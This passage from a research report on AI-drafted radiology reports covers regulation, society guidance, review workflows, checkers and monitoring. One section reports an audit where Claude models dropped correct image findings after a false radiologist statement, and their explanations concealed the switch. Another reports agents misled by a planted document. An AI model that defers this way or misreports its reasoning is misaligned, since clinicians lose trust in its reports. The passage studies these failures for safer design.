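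The FDA pointed manufacturers to an existing alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future updates in the plan and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make those updates without a new application each time. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but does not think it solves what it sees as the main problem, the amount of evidence the FDA demands for software that covers many findings.

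### Human oversight and logs in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions on human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. They apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Software that drafts reports from images would almost certainly be high-risk, but software that drafts them from text might not be, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

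*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the human oversight provision, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must also enable the people in charge of oversight to remain aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

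The AI Act requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act doesn't adequately address bias caused by a system's design or the setting in which people use it. The analysis also concludes that the duty will probably be hard to enforce. An on-screen warning that people tend to trust software too much would make radiologists aware of the problem, but it might not change how many wrong drafts they sign.

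The Act's one strict rule about checking applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and does not cover cancer diagnosis. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Developers must build high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works after it goes on sale. Hospitals that control the logs must keep them for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A missed nodule may not be noticed until the next scan a year later, so a hospital that wants to investigate such cases should keep its logs for longer than six months.

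None of these duties applies to AI medical devices yet. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but the EU postponed them in 2026 by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas the Act lists separately.

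One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The duties could also change before they apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting particular requirements of the Act where they overlap with sector rules, such as those for medical devices. A parliamentary committee has also backed most of the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the medical device rules, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. For now, drafting software that counts as a medical device must comply with the existing device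 law.

### Laws that address the clinician

The FDA's guidance and Article 14 mainly concern software makers, while Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, covers the health care practitioners who use the software. They may use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI.

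This comes close to directly requiring radiologists to validate every AI-drafted report, but the law requires them to review the record and does not specifically require them to compare it with the scan. A radiologist who carefully read only the text of a draft the AI generated from the scan could plausibly claim to have reviewed the record, but she would have had no way of noticing that the draft had missed a tumour.

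Since January 2025, health facilities and practices in California that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human (Assembly Bill 3030). Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, which gives clinics an incentive to review AI text. The law is more relevant to plain-language summaries for patients than to the diagnostic report itself. Other states may follow. The ACR reports that Pennsylvania's House of Representatives has passed a bill on AI in health care that emphasises transparency and physician oversight.

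In the United Kingdom, the most relevant rule is in the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which predate AI drafting. They require employers to ensure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of each X-ray or CT examination. The regulations assign such tasks to people the employer has authorised, so software alone does not seem able to fulfil them. The person doesn't have to be a radiologist, and specially trained radiographers report many X-rays in British hospitals. The regulations don't cover MRI or ultrasound, which don't use ionising radiation. Software that analyses the images is subject to separate medical device rules.

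In Japan, only physicians may practise medicine. In a December 2018 notice, the health ministry explained how this rule applies to AI that supports diagnosis and treatment. Under the notice, AI is a tool that provides information, while the physician makes the final decision and is responsible for it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classes AI in medical devices as a "high-impact" use. Companies that provide such systems must arrange for human supervision and keep documents on their safety measures.

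The World Health Organization (WHO) has published advice for governments, developers and health services, but it has no power to regulate software. Its January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of data such as text and images, contains more than 40 recommendations. The WHO warns that automation bias could lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed. It also recommends that independent auditors assess widely used models after release and publish the results separately for different groups of users. Such audits would go further than most of the binding rules because they would examine what happens when people use the models.

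### What the professional societies expect

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has produced the most detailed standards for radiology. Its Council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at the 2026 annual meeting, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. The parameter, which the ACR wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, covers generative AI as well as older detection software.

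In a preview of the document, the ACR recommends that only a "qualified end-user" should use imaging AI. This is a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the AI and has training in the particular model, including how to judge whether its output is valid.

The College also recommends against communicating or permanently storing AI output unless a qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. Under this recommendation, an unchecked draft should not appear in the patient's record, where an emergency doctor might act on it. Northwestern followed the same principle in its trial.

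The practice parameter states that broad image-reading models, which produce a whole description instead of an answer to one question, are not currently regulated by the FDA for use in patient care and are not on the US market. The FDA's guidance is clear that software for analysing medical images is a device, so "not currently regulated" here means that no such model has been authorised. A breakthrough designation is not an authorisation. The ACR advises extra oversight for these models, which may include review by an ethics board and by the practice's lawyers.

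The practice parameter is advisory, like the FDA's guidance. The College describes it as an educational tool and says it should not be used to establish a legal standard of care.

*ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced an AI accreditation programme for radiology facilities, which will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at how a facility governs its AI, tests it locally before use, trains staff and monitors performance. The programme will include some software that the FDA does not regulate as a device, so it could cover text-based drafting, which otherwise gets little outside scrutiny.

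The ACR also runs a national registry, Assess-AI, that compares how AI products perform at different sites, and it plans to add an automated assessment of report-drafting models. If that assessment uses language models to grade drafts, it may undercount omissions, as the models tested by Bologna and colleagues did.

ACR's *Sustaining Radiology for the Future* predicts that many radiologists will have to learn to proofread AI drafts efficiently, and says this will at best be like working with a senior resident. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a supervising radiologist can ask a resident whether she looked at the lung apices and can learn over several months which mistakes she tends to make. A software update can change a model's typical mistakes overnight, so what a radiologist has learned about them may no longer apply.

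The College explains in a patient handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, that radiologists remain responsible for reading the images and that the FDA has not authorised any device to interpret them without a doctor.

In January 2024, radiology societies from several parts of the world issued a joint statement on AI, with Adrian Brady, chair of the European Society of Radiology's board, as lead author. AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* describes it as a guide for developers, regulators and buyers, with methods for monitoring AI tools and judging whether they might be suitable to work autonomously. The statement covers radiology AI in general and came too early to address today's drafting products.

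The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has addressed generative AI more directly, publishing one position statement on generative AI and another on autonomous AI. Its president, John Slavotinek, asked members to supervise the tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists issued guidance in 2024 on how imaging departments should introduce AI and monitor it afterwards. That guidance, too, covers AI tools in general and does not specifically address signing generative drafts.

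### The rules side by side

| Text | Binding? | Who reviews? | What do they review? | When? | Does anyone test the quality of review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | No, but the exemption it interprets is law | A health professional | The draft and the basis for its recommendations | Before the report is final | No. Some developers may need to test usability |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from August 2028 for AI medical devices | Competent people assigned by the hospital | How the system works and what it produces | While the system is in use | No specific test |
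| WHO guidance on large multimodal models | No | Independent auditors, in addition to clinicians | The model's effects on its users and on patients | After large-scale release | Possibly, as part of an audit |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Yes | The practitioner who uses the AI | All records created with AI | Not specified | No |
| UK radiation regulations | Yes | A person authorised by the employer | The result of each X-ray or CT | After the examination | Only through general clinical audit |
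| Japanese health ministry notice | It interprets a binding law | A physician | The information the AI provides | Before the final decision | No |
| ACR practice parameter | No | A practitioner who can read the images without AI | The AI's output | Before permanent storage | Optional monitoring of how users respond to the AI |

At least in principle, two of these texts prevent a hospital from treating a quick read of the draft as enough. The British regulations require an evaluation of the examination itself, and the ACR wants a reviewer who could have interpreted the scan alone. The Texas law is the broadest, since it applies to every record, but it is vaguer about what the practitioner should compare the record with.

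The last column is nearly empty. A regulator can inspect a product or a log fairly easily, but can't tell whether a radiologist reviews drafts well unless somebody knows which drafts were wrong. The ACR comes closest to asking for this information. It suggests that practices may monitor how often users override or modify AI results, to identify people who need more training and models that perform poorly.

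That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how good the drafts are. Suppose the monitoring report shows that two radiologists each changed 5% of their drafts. If 5% of the first radiologist's drafts contained an important error, and those are the drafts she corrected, she caught them all. If 15% of the second radiologist's drafts contained one, she missed at least two thirds of them.

### Keeping records and being right

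A single law often requires both traceability and accuracy, so the two duties are easy to confuse. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs in one article and "an appropriate level of accuracy" in another. Developers must state their system's measured accuracy in the instructions for use, but the second article does not set a minimum figure for all systems.

A hospital fulfils a logging duty for each report. It can show an inspector which model wrote the draft, which images the model received and who signed the result. Accuracy duties mostly concern the product as a whole. The FDA assesses how a regulated device performs across many patients before it goes on sale, and the ACR recommends that practices test a model on their own patients against targets they set in advance. A product that meets all of those targets can still produce a wrong report for an individual patient.

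The hypothetical hospital with 1,000 chest X-rays could pass an inspection that checked only its records if it had complete logs of all 35 wrong reports, a current inventory of its software and a valid signature on every report.

The ACR's practice parameter keeps the two kinds of duty fairly separate. For records, practices should list every model they use, with its version, introduction date, intended purpose and user training. Manufacturers should announce new versions before releasing them, and the ACR encourages them to disclose which images or text the model used and why it rejected an unsuitable scan. This information would help with some failures that show up in logs, such as an X-ray that never reached the model.

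To check accuracy, practices should test a model locally, monitor its performance and discuss possible AI-related harm in their usual peer review. But these steps mainly measure the model, so a practice that followed all of them would still have to measure separately how many errors remain in reports after a radiologist signs them.

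## How can review be organised so that it catches errors?

A radiologist is probably less likely to repeat a draft's mistakes if she reads the scan before opening the draft. But the direct evidence for this order is thin, and readers who commit to an answer first also ignore some good advice. Software that checks only the text can catch contradictions in a report, but it can't verify that the scan was read correctly.

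### A review in six steps

A careful review of an image-based draft could run like this:

1. The radiologist reads the scan without the draft and notes her main findings.
2. She opens the draft and checks every finding in it against the scan.
3. She goes through the scan region by region, looking for anything that she and the draft have both missed.
4. She checks sides, measurements and comparisons with earlier scans.
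5. She corrects the text and makes sure the impression still matches the findings.
6. She signs, or asks a colleague first if she and the draft still disagree about something important.

Researchers have directly tested whether reading the scan first helps. The other steps are based mainly on professional judgement and indirect evidence, and no published trial seems to have tested the full sequence with AI drafts.

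A radiologist can check the stated findings more easily if she knows where each sentence came from. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design proposal, recommends that the software show whether it took a sentence from a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or a finding the radiologist has confirmed. She could then spend most of her time on the sentences that only the AI model supports. But she may still misjudge a finding even when she looks in the right place. In the double-reading study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed only about half of the false alarms.

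The region-by-region search is meant to catch abnormalities that nobody has looked at. *RadAI* (2026), which describes software for teaching people where to look on chest X-rays, attributes roughly a third of misses to search errors, in which the reader's eyes never reach the abnormality. In the other misses, the reader looked at the abnormality but didn't recognise it or thought it was harmless, so even a perfect search would prevent only about a third of misses.

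*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) advises ultrasound operators to treat an automated measurement as preliminary, confirm that the software has placed its markers on the right structures, and measure again by hand if in doubt. This advice also suits radiologists.

Comparisons require the earlier images, not just the earlier report. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 43-year-old woman whose radiologist in 2015 judged the calcium deposits in her right breast to be benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits, previously passed as stable, had slowly increased and looked suspicious. A biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. A draft that copied "stable" from an old report would have repeated the mistake.

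The radiologist should reread the whole report after editing it. If she deletes a false nodule from the findings, for example, the impression may still recommend a CT to follow it up.

### Scan first or draft first?

A second opinion is most useful when the two readers make different mistakes. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain haemorrhages on CT, the radiologists missed 12 haemorrhages and the AI missed 45, but none were missed by both. A radiologist who lets the draft guide where she looks may start to miss what the AI misses, as the mammography readers did in the study by Taib and colleagues.

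*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether it matters when radiologists see the AI's answers. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

| | AI shown from the start | Own reading first |
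|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading first seems to have protected the radiologists slightly from the AI's errors, but it also led them to disregard some of its good advice. They revised only about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate (94% on all findings) than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

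On the clear-cut findings, reading first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. But both differences could be due to chance, and the calculation gives a missed emergency the same weight as a trivial false alarm. For findings that needed immediate care, the radiologists reported what the AI had flagged about as often in either order (67% and 65%).

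The mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues does not show much benefit from deciding before seeing the AI's advice either. Radiologists followed wrong advice about a third of the time, whether they saw it before or after making their own decision. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of those who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may need radiologists to read the images unaided and write down their opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

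Evidence from outside radiology is mixed on whether it helps reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. But in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made their own diagnosis first then converged strongly on the AI's. Those who worked alongside the AI from the start agreed with it less and were no less accurate.

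Radiologists who read first can still benefit from AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read mammograms alone, then looked again with the AI's output. They changed their category in 9.7% of readings, and the share of suspicious breasts they recognised as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. (A panel of experts decided which breasts were suspicious, so these figures don't show how many cancers the residents found.)

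Another option is to show the AI's answer only when it contradicts the reader's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people comparing faces. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and changed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted it. Overall, they did not perform significantly better than with other ways of presenting the advice. In radiology, software could compare the radiologist's findings with its own draft and show her only the differences. This would save reading time, but it would hide any errors that both had made.

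The AI has to work independently too. In a sample of 58 cases from *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that this could create a loop in which a clinician's mistake shapes the model's answer, which then seems to confirm the mistake. To avoid this, the software should save its draft before it receives the radiologist's impression.

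### What reading first costs in time

Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra stage to slow readers down, but both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average. Individual readers' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of software that marks lung nodules on CT. Compared with reading without AI, radiologists took 78 seconds longer per scan when they saw the marks after their own reading, and 11 seconds less when they saw them during it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second estimate is almost uninformative, because the data are compatible with anything from eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost.

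Reading a simple X-ray before seeing the AI draft may add little time. In the eye-tracking study by Khoobi and colleagues, the more experienced readers looked at each X-ray for only 6 to 8 seconds. A chest CT takes far longer, but a radiologist has to examine the scan anyway to validate a draft properly, so reading first adds only the time she needs to compare her findings with the draft. If it adds several minutes per scan, she may not have been examining the scans fully before.

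### Blame in a mock malpractice case

Reading the scan twice may also protect the radiologist in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 282 people to judge an invented case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke and had a brain CT. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. A doctor then gave the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

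Some participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of these, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, first without the AI and then with it. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) of them sided with the patient. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to do so, but the figures give 41%.)

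The experiment measured blame. The radiologist makes the same mistake and the patient suffers the same injury in both versions, so the result can't show whether a second reading prevents mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues presume it does, but they did not test this. The participants also answered an online questionnaire about a short written case, which is very different from sitting through a trial. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame if the AI had also missed the problem.

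If a hospital introduces double reading mainly for legal protection, the first reading could become a formality. A radiologist could glance at the scan, record "normal" and open the draft, and the log would still show two readings.

### What automated checkers can catch

Software can check a report before or after the radiologist edits it. The simplest checkers use fixed rules, which can flag a nodule described as on the left in the findings but on the right in the impression. Language models can detect contradictions that are harder to capture with rules, such as "no fracture" in one sentence and advice about healing bone in another.

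RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, published in February 2026, describes models that check chest X-ray reports for four kinds of error: a missing or misplaced "no", confusion of left and right, wrong statements about change over time, and transcription mistakes. The best was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training on reports containing deliberate errors. It had an F1 score of 0.780, compared with 0.538 without that training.

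The researchers then ran this model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports. Both models flagged the same kind of error in 606 reports, or about one in 91. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 (about half), and at least one confirmed it in 163 (about four fifths), so the measured accuracy of the flags depends on how many radiologists have to agree.

Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 Chinese emergency reports that a senior colleague had not yet reviewed. It flagged 207 reports, and 117 of the flags (56.5%) were true errors. One error in the hospital's reports was a liver lesion recorded as 1.2 cm in the findings and 1.2 mm in the impression. The most common true error was omission, with 56 cases. Shen and colleagues use this term for something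 missing from the text, such as a finding that the radiologist described but left out of the impression, and not for a finding that the radiologist never saw.

The other 90 flags were false alarms, although the reviewers thought 17 of them could improve the report. There was roughly one false alarm for every nine reports, which a busy department might tolerate if each takes a few seconds to dismiss. The 56.5% doesn't measure how many errors the model missed. In a separate test with 64 planted errors, the model found 84.4% when its instructions included six example reports, but 60.9% without them.

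### Rules and a language model combined

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared rules alone with rules plus a language model in an October 2026 simulation. The simulation tested six AI agents, which are language models that can use other software and take actions, on radiology paperwork such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. It used 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version with a plausible but misleading statement in one document.

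Each agent worked through every version with only ordinary access controls, then with 11 rules, then with the rules and a language model that checked each entry before the agent could save it. An error counted as serious if it could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Safeguard | Runs with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls only | 19.4% | – | – |
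| Rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and language model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

The two safeguards together prevented about a third of the serious errors, though the small improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance. In one case, a CT showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the treating doctor. The previous day's X-ray report mentioned a phone call about a different finding. When an agent tried to add that call to the record for the CT, a rule blocked the entry because the source belonged to another examination.

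About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. This did little harm in the simulation because the agent could try again, but in a hospital somebody might have to deal with each one.

Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened that document, and 58% of the wrong statements they wrote in those runs cited it as the source, so those statements were traceable but still false. A rule can confirm that a cited letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that the letter is right about which lung has collapsed. Using a larger language model as the checker did not reduce the errors further in the two agents tested with it.

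### Why a text checker can't judge the scan

Suppose two patients have identical reports that say "no pneumothorax", but one of them has a pneumothorax. A checker that reads only the reports can't tell the two cases apart. Passing both would miss the error, and flagging both would raise a false alarm. A more capable language model won't help, because the difference between the patients is in the scans. Other text, such as a nurse's note about a chest drain, can sometimes reveal the error, but often no such text exists.

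A department can use a text checker to catch "left" where the radiologist meant "right", but finding no errors this way doesn't mean that anyone has validated the draft. To find a missed pneumothorax, a checker must also use the image, as the classifier-based system in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* does.

### AI reviewers can defer too

An AI reviewer that sees the image may still defer to what it is told. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a pilot audit from August 2026, tested this with four Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again.

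The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, had answered 13 of the questions correctly on its own. It gave up one of these answers when the false finding came from the tool, but ten when the finding supposedly came from a radiologist. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave up most of its correct answers in both conditions.

The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm and no sign of overexpanded lungs. After it received the false statement, it reported overexpanded lungs and the loss of that curve, and noted its agreement with the radiologist. An auditor who read only the second explanation would have thought the model had seen these signs on the image.

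The audit was very small, and the two kinds of false finding differed in how they reached the model as well as in their named source. The model requested the tool's finding and received it as a data record, while the radiologist's finding appeared as ordinary text in the conversation. Something other than the word "radiologist" may therefore have changed the answers. But an AI reviewer that receives a signed report is in a similar position, because it also gets a radiologist's statement as text.

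A better design would have the AI reviewer answer before it receives the report, save that answer, and use ordinary software to compare it with the report, so that the model can't revise it. Answering first isn't enough on its own, since all four models had done that.

### Monitoring drafts and radiologists

Departments can easily monitor edits, as the ACR suggests, but a low edit rate can mean either good drafts or poor checking. Let *d* be the share of drafts with an important error and *c* the share of those errors that radiologists correct. If we ignore changes of style, then

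drafts corrected = *d* × *c*

errors left in signed reports = *d* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose radiologists correct 2% of drafts. If 2.1% of the drafts had an error, the radiologists caught about 95% of the errors, and about 0.1% of the reports still contain one. If 10% of the drafts had an error, they caught 20% of the errors, and 8% of the reports still contain one.

*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) shows that how often a radiologist agrees with software can be a misleading measure of performance, so a manager who looked only at agreement might pick the wrong person for extra training. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with known findings, with and without software that marked abnormalities. One agreed with the software in 94.6% of cases, compared with 71.4% and 77.4% for the other two. This radiologist did best where the software had correctly marked an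 abnormality, getting 99% of those cases right. But on 12 X-rays where the software had missed something, the same radiologist was right on two with the software and eight without it. The other two did slightly better on those X-rays with the software than without it.

Test cases can show whether a low edit rate means that drafts contain few errors or that radiologists miss them. A hospital could take old scans with a confirmed diagnosis, attach drafts with planted errors, and measure how many its radiologists correct. If they correct 40% of the planted errors and edit 2% of real drafts to fix an error, then about 5% of real drafts had an error (0.02 ÷ 0.4), and about 3% of signed reports still do. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that radiologists don't try harder when they suspect a test. The test should include many drafts that leave out a finding,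 and the hospital must keep the test reports out of patients' records.

A hospital can measure errors in signed reports directly through blind second reads, in which a second radiologist interprets a sample of scans without seeing the draft or the report, and somebody then compares the two readings. If a hospital samples 500 reports and finds 15 important errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.8% to 4.9%. This is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in the department, but not to judge individuals. With 20 radiologists, each would have 25 reports in the sample and, on average, less than one error. The hospital could also review extra reports that radiologists signed unusually fast or without any change, as long as it counts these separately from the random sample.

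Second readers also miss findings. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, AI detected 24 brain haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist missed eight of them too.

Checking reports against pathology results avoids this problem, but it is slow and mostly tests findings that somebody reported. A patient reported to have no nodule is unlikely to have a lung biopsy. To find omissions, the hospital also has to reread the earlier scans of patients newly diagnosed with cancer.

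Usage records can suggest which reports to review first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used records from 148 radiologists who received AI alerts about blood clots in the lungs. The records showed how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's prediction to view it, how long they took to write and sign the report, and how disagreement with the AI varied with the time of day. If a hospital's radiologists almost never disagreed with drafts at 4 a.m., for example, the hospital could sample more of its night-time reports.

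A hospital should repeat its tests when the software changes. Elnaeem advises departments to recheck automated measurements after each new version. Rerunning the same test cases would show whether the new version makes errors that the radiologists haven't learned to expect.

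## Does every AI-drafted report need a radiologist's review?

Drafts that describe a whole scan probably do need a radiologist's review for now, because nobody has measured how the models fail on most of the findings they might report. The case for an exemption is stronger for software with one narrow job, such as identifying chest X-rays that are clearly normal, but much of the evidence for it comes from tests in which radiologists still read every image.

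The profession is divided. In an informal poll by RSNA at its 2025 meeting, 68.4% of respondents agreed with the radiologist Warren Gefter that AI is not accurate or reliable enough to interpret chest X-rays by itself. The other 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, who argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them doesn't require a medical degree.

### The case for reviewing every draft

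A drafting model can report thousands of findings, and Louis Blankemeier, the chief executive of Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one isn't feasible. Rare findings are the hardest to test. If a developer can find only 30 X-rays that show a rare condition and the software gets all 30 right, it could still miss up to about 10% of such cases in practice.

Software can also behave differently at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset its threshold because its inputs or scores had shifted from the earlier data. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that some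 studies have found lower sensitivity in patients from ethnic minorities.

A model may also lack important information about the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the chest X-ray is normal. A report that reads only "normal" could be accurate about the image and still delay a cancer diagnosis. Some newer drafting systems do receive the clinical history, so this argument may weaken with time.

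Routine use of AI may also weaken doctors' skills. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it.

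But the colonoscopy study complicates the case for universal review. The doctors used AI as an assistant and still carried out every examination themselves, so if their skills did decline, having a human in the loop didn't prevent it. Radiologists probably need to read some scans without AI to keep their skills, and requiring them to check every draft doesn't guarantee that they will.

Patients seem to want a person involved. Nash and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

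### The case against

The United Kingdom has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Nash and colleagues, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to an unreviewed draft may be no report for a month. Shorter delays can matter too. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Singapore where AI results were ready on average 819 minutes (nearly 14 hours) before the radiologist's approved report.

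Careful review also takes time and effort. Hong told RSNA that reviewing and revising a draft can be at least as burdensome as writing the report from scratch. A department that needs to save time may therefore give its radiologists less time to review each draft, until they do little more than confirm that the text looks like a report. Such a review delays the patient's report and adds almost no protection.

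Finally, a reviewer can make a correct draft wrong. She might delete a real nodule because she thinks it is a blood vessel, or add a pneumonia that isn't there. The better the drafts are, the more these errors matter.

### A simple model of review

Let *d* be the share of drafts with an important error, *m* the share of those that review leaves wrong, and *s* the share of sound drafts that review makes wrong. Then the share of final reports with an important error is

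*dm* + (1 − *d*)*s*

The table uses illustrative figures of 40% for *m* and 1% for *s*.

| Drafts with an error | Errors left by the reviewer | Errors added by the reviewer | Final reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.39% |

Review reduces errors by about two fifths if 5% of drafts contain one, but increases them by about two fifths if only 1% do. The break-even point, a draft error rate of about 1.6%, is very sensitive to *s*. If reviewers introduced errors into only one in 1,000 sound drafts, review would halve the errors even at a draft error rate of 1%.

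Hardly any studies have measured *s* for draft reports. In a roughly comparable lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists working with AI were wrong in about 6.7% of the readings where the AI was right, and overall they made more than three times as many errors as the AI alone. But they were making their own diagnoses, while someone checking a draft can simply leave a correct sentence alone, so the true *s* for radiology drafts is probably much lower.

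Current drafts also seem to contain enough errors for review to help. In the Mayo Clinic study, 3.1% of MAIRA-X drafts had a critical error even by the stricter count. With the illustrative figures for *m* and *s*, review would reduce that to about 2.2%. CT drafts are much worse, so review could improve them more.

The model leaves out how serious each error is. At a draft error rate of 1%, review removes 0.6 errors per 100 reports and adds about 1. Review still reduces total harm if the errors it removes are, on average, at least 1.7 times as harmful as those it adds. This could happen if it catches missed tumours but adds unnecessary follow-up scans.

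The formula also treats *m* as fixed, although radiologists may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Because *d* is an average, software with an overall error rate of 1% could be wrong about 20% of patients with an unusual disease. The formula also leaves out delay, the other work a radiologist could do in the same time, and the benefit of having somebody there to notice when the software starts to fail.

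### AI alone, radiologists alone and the two together

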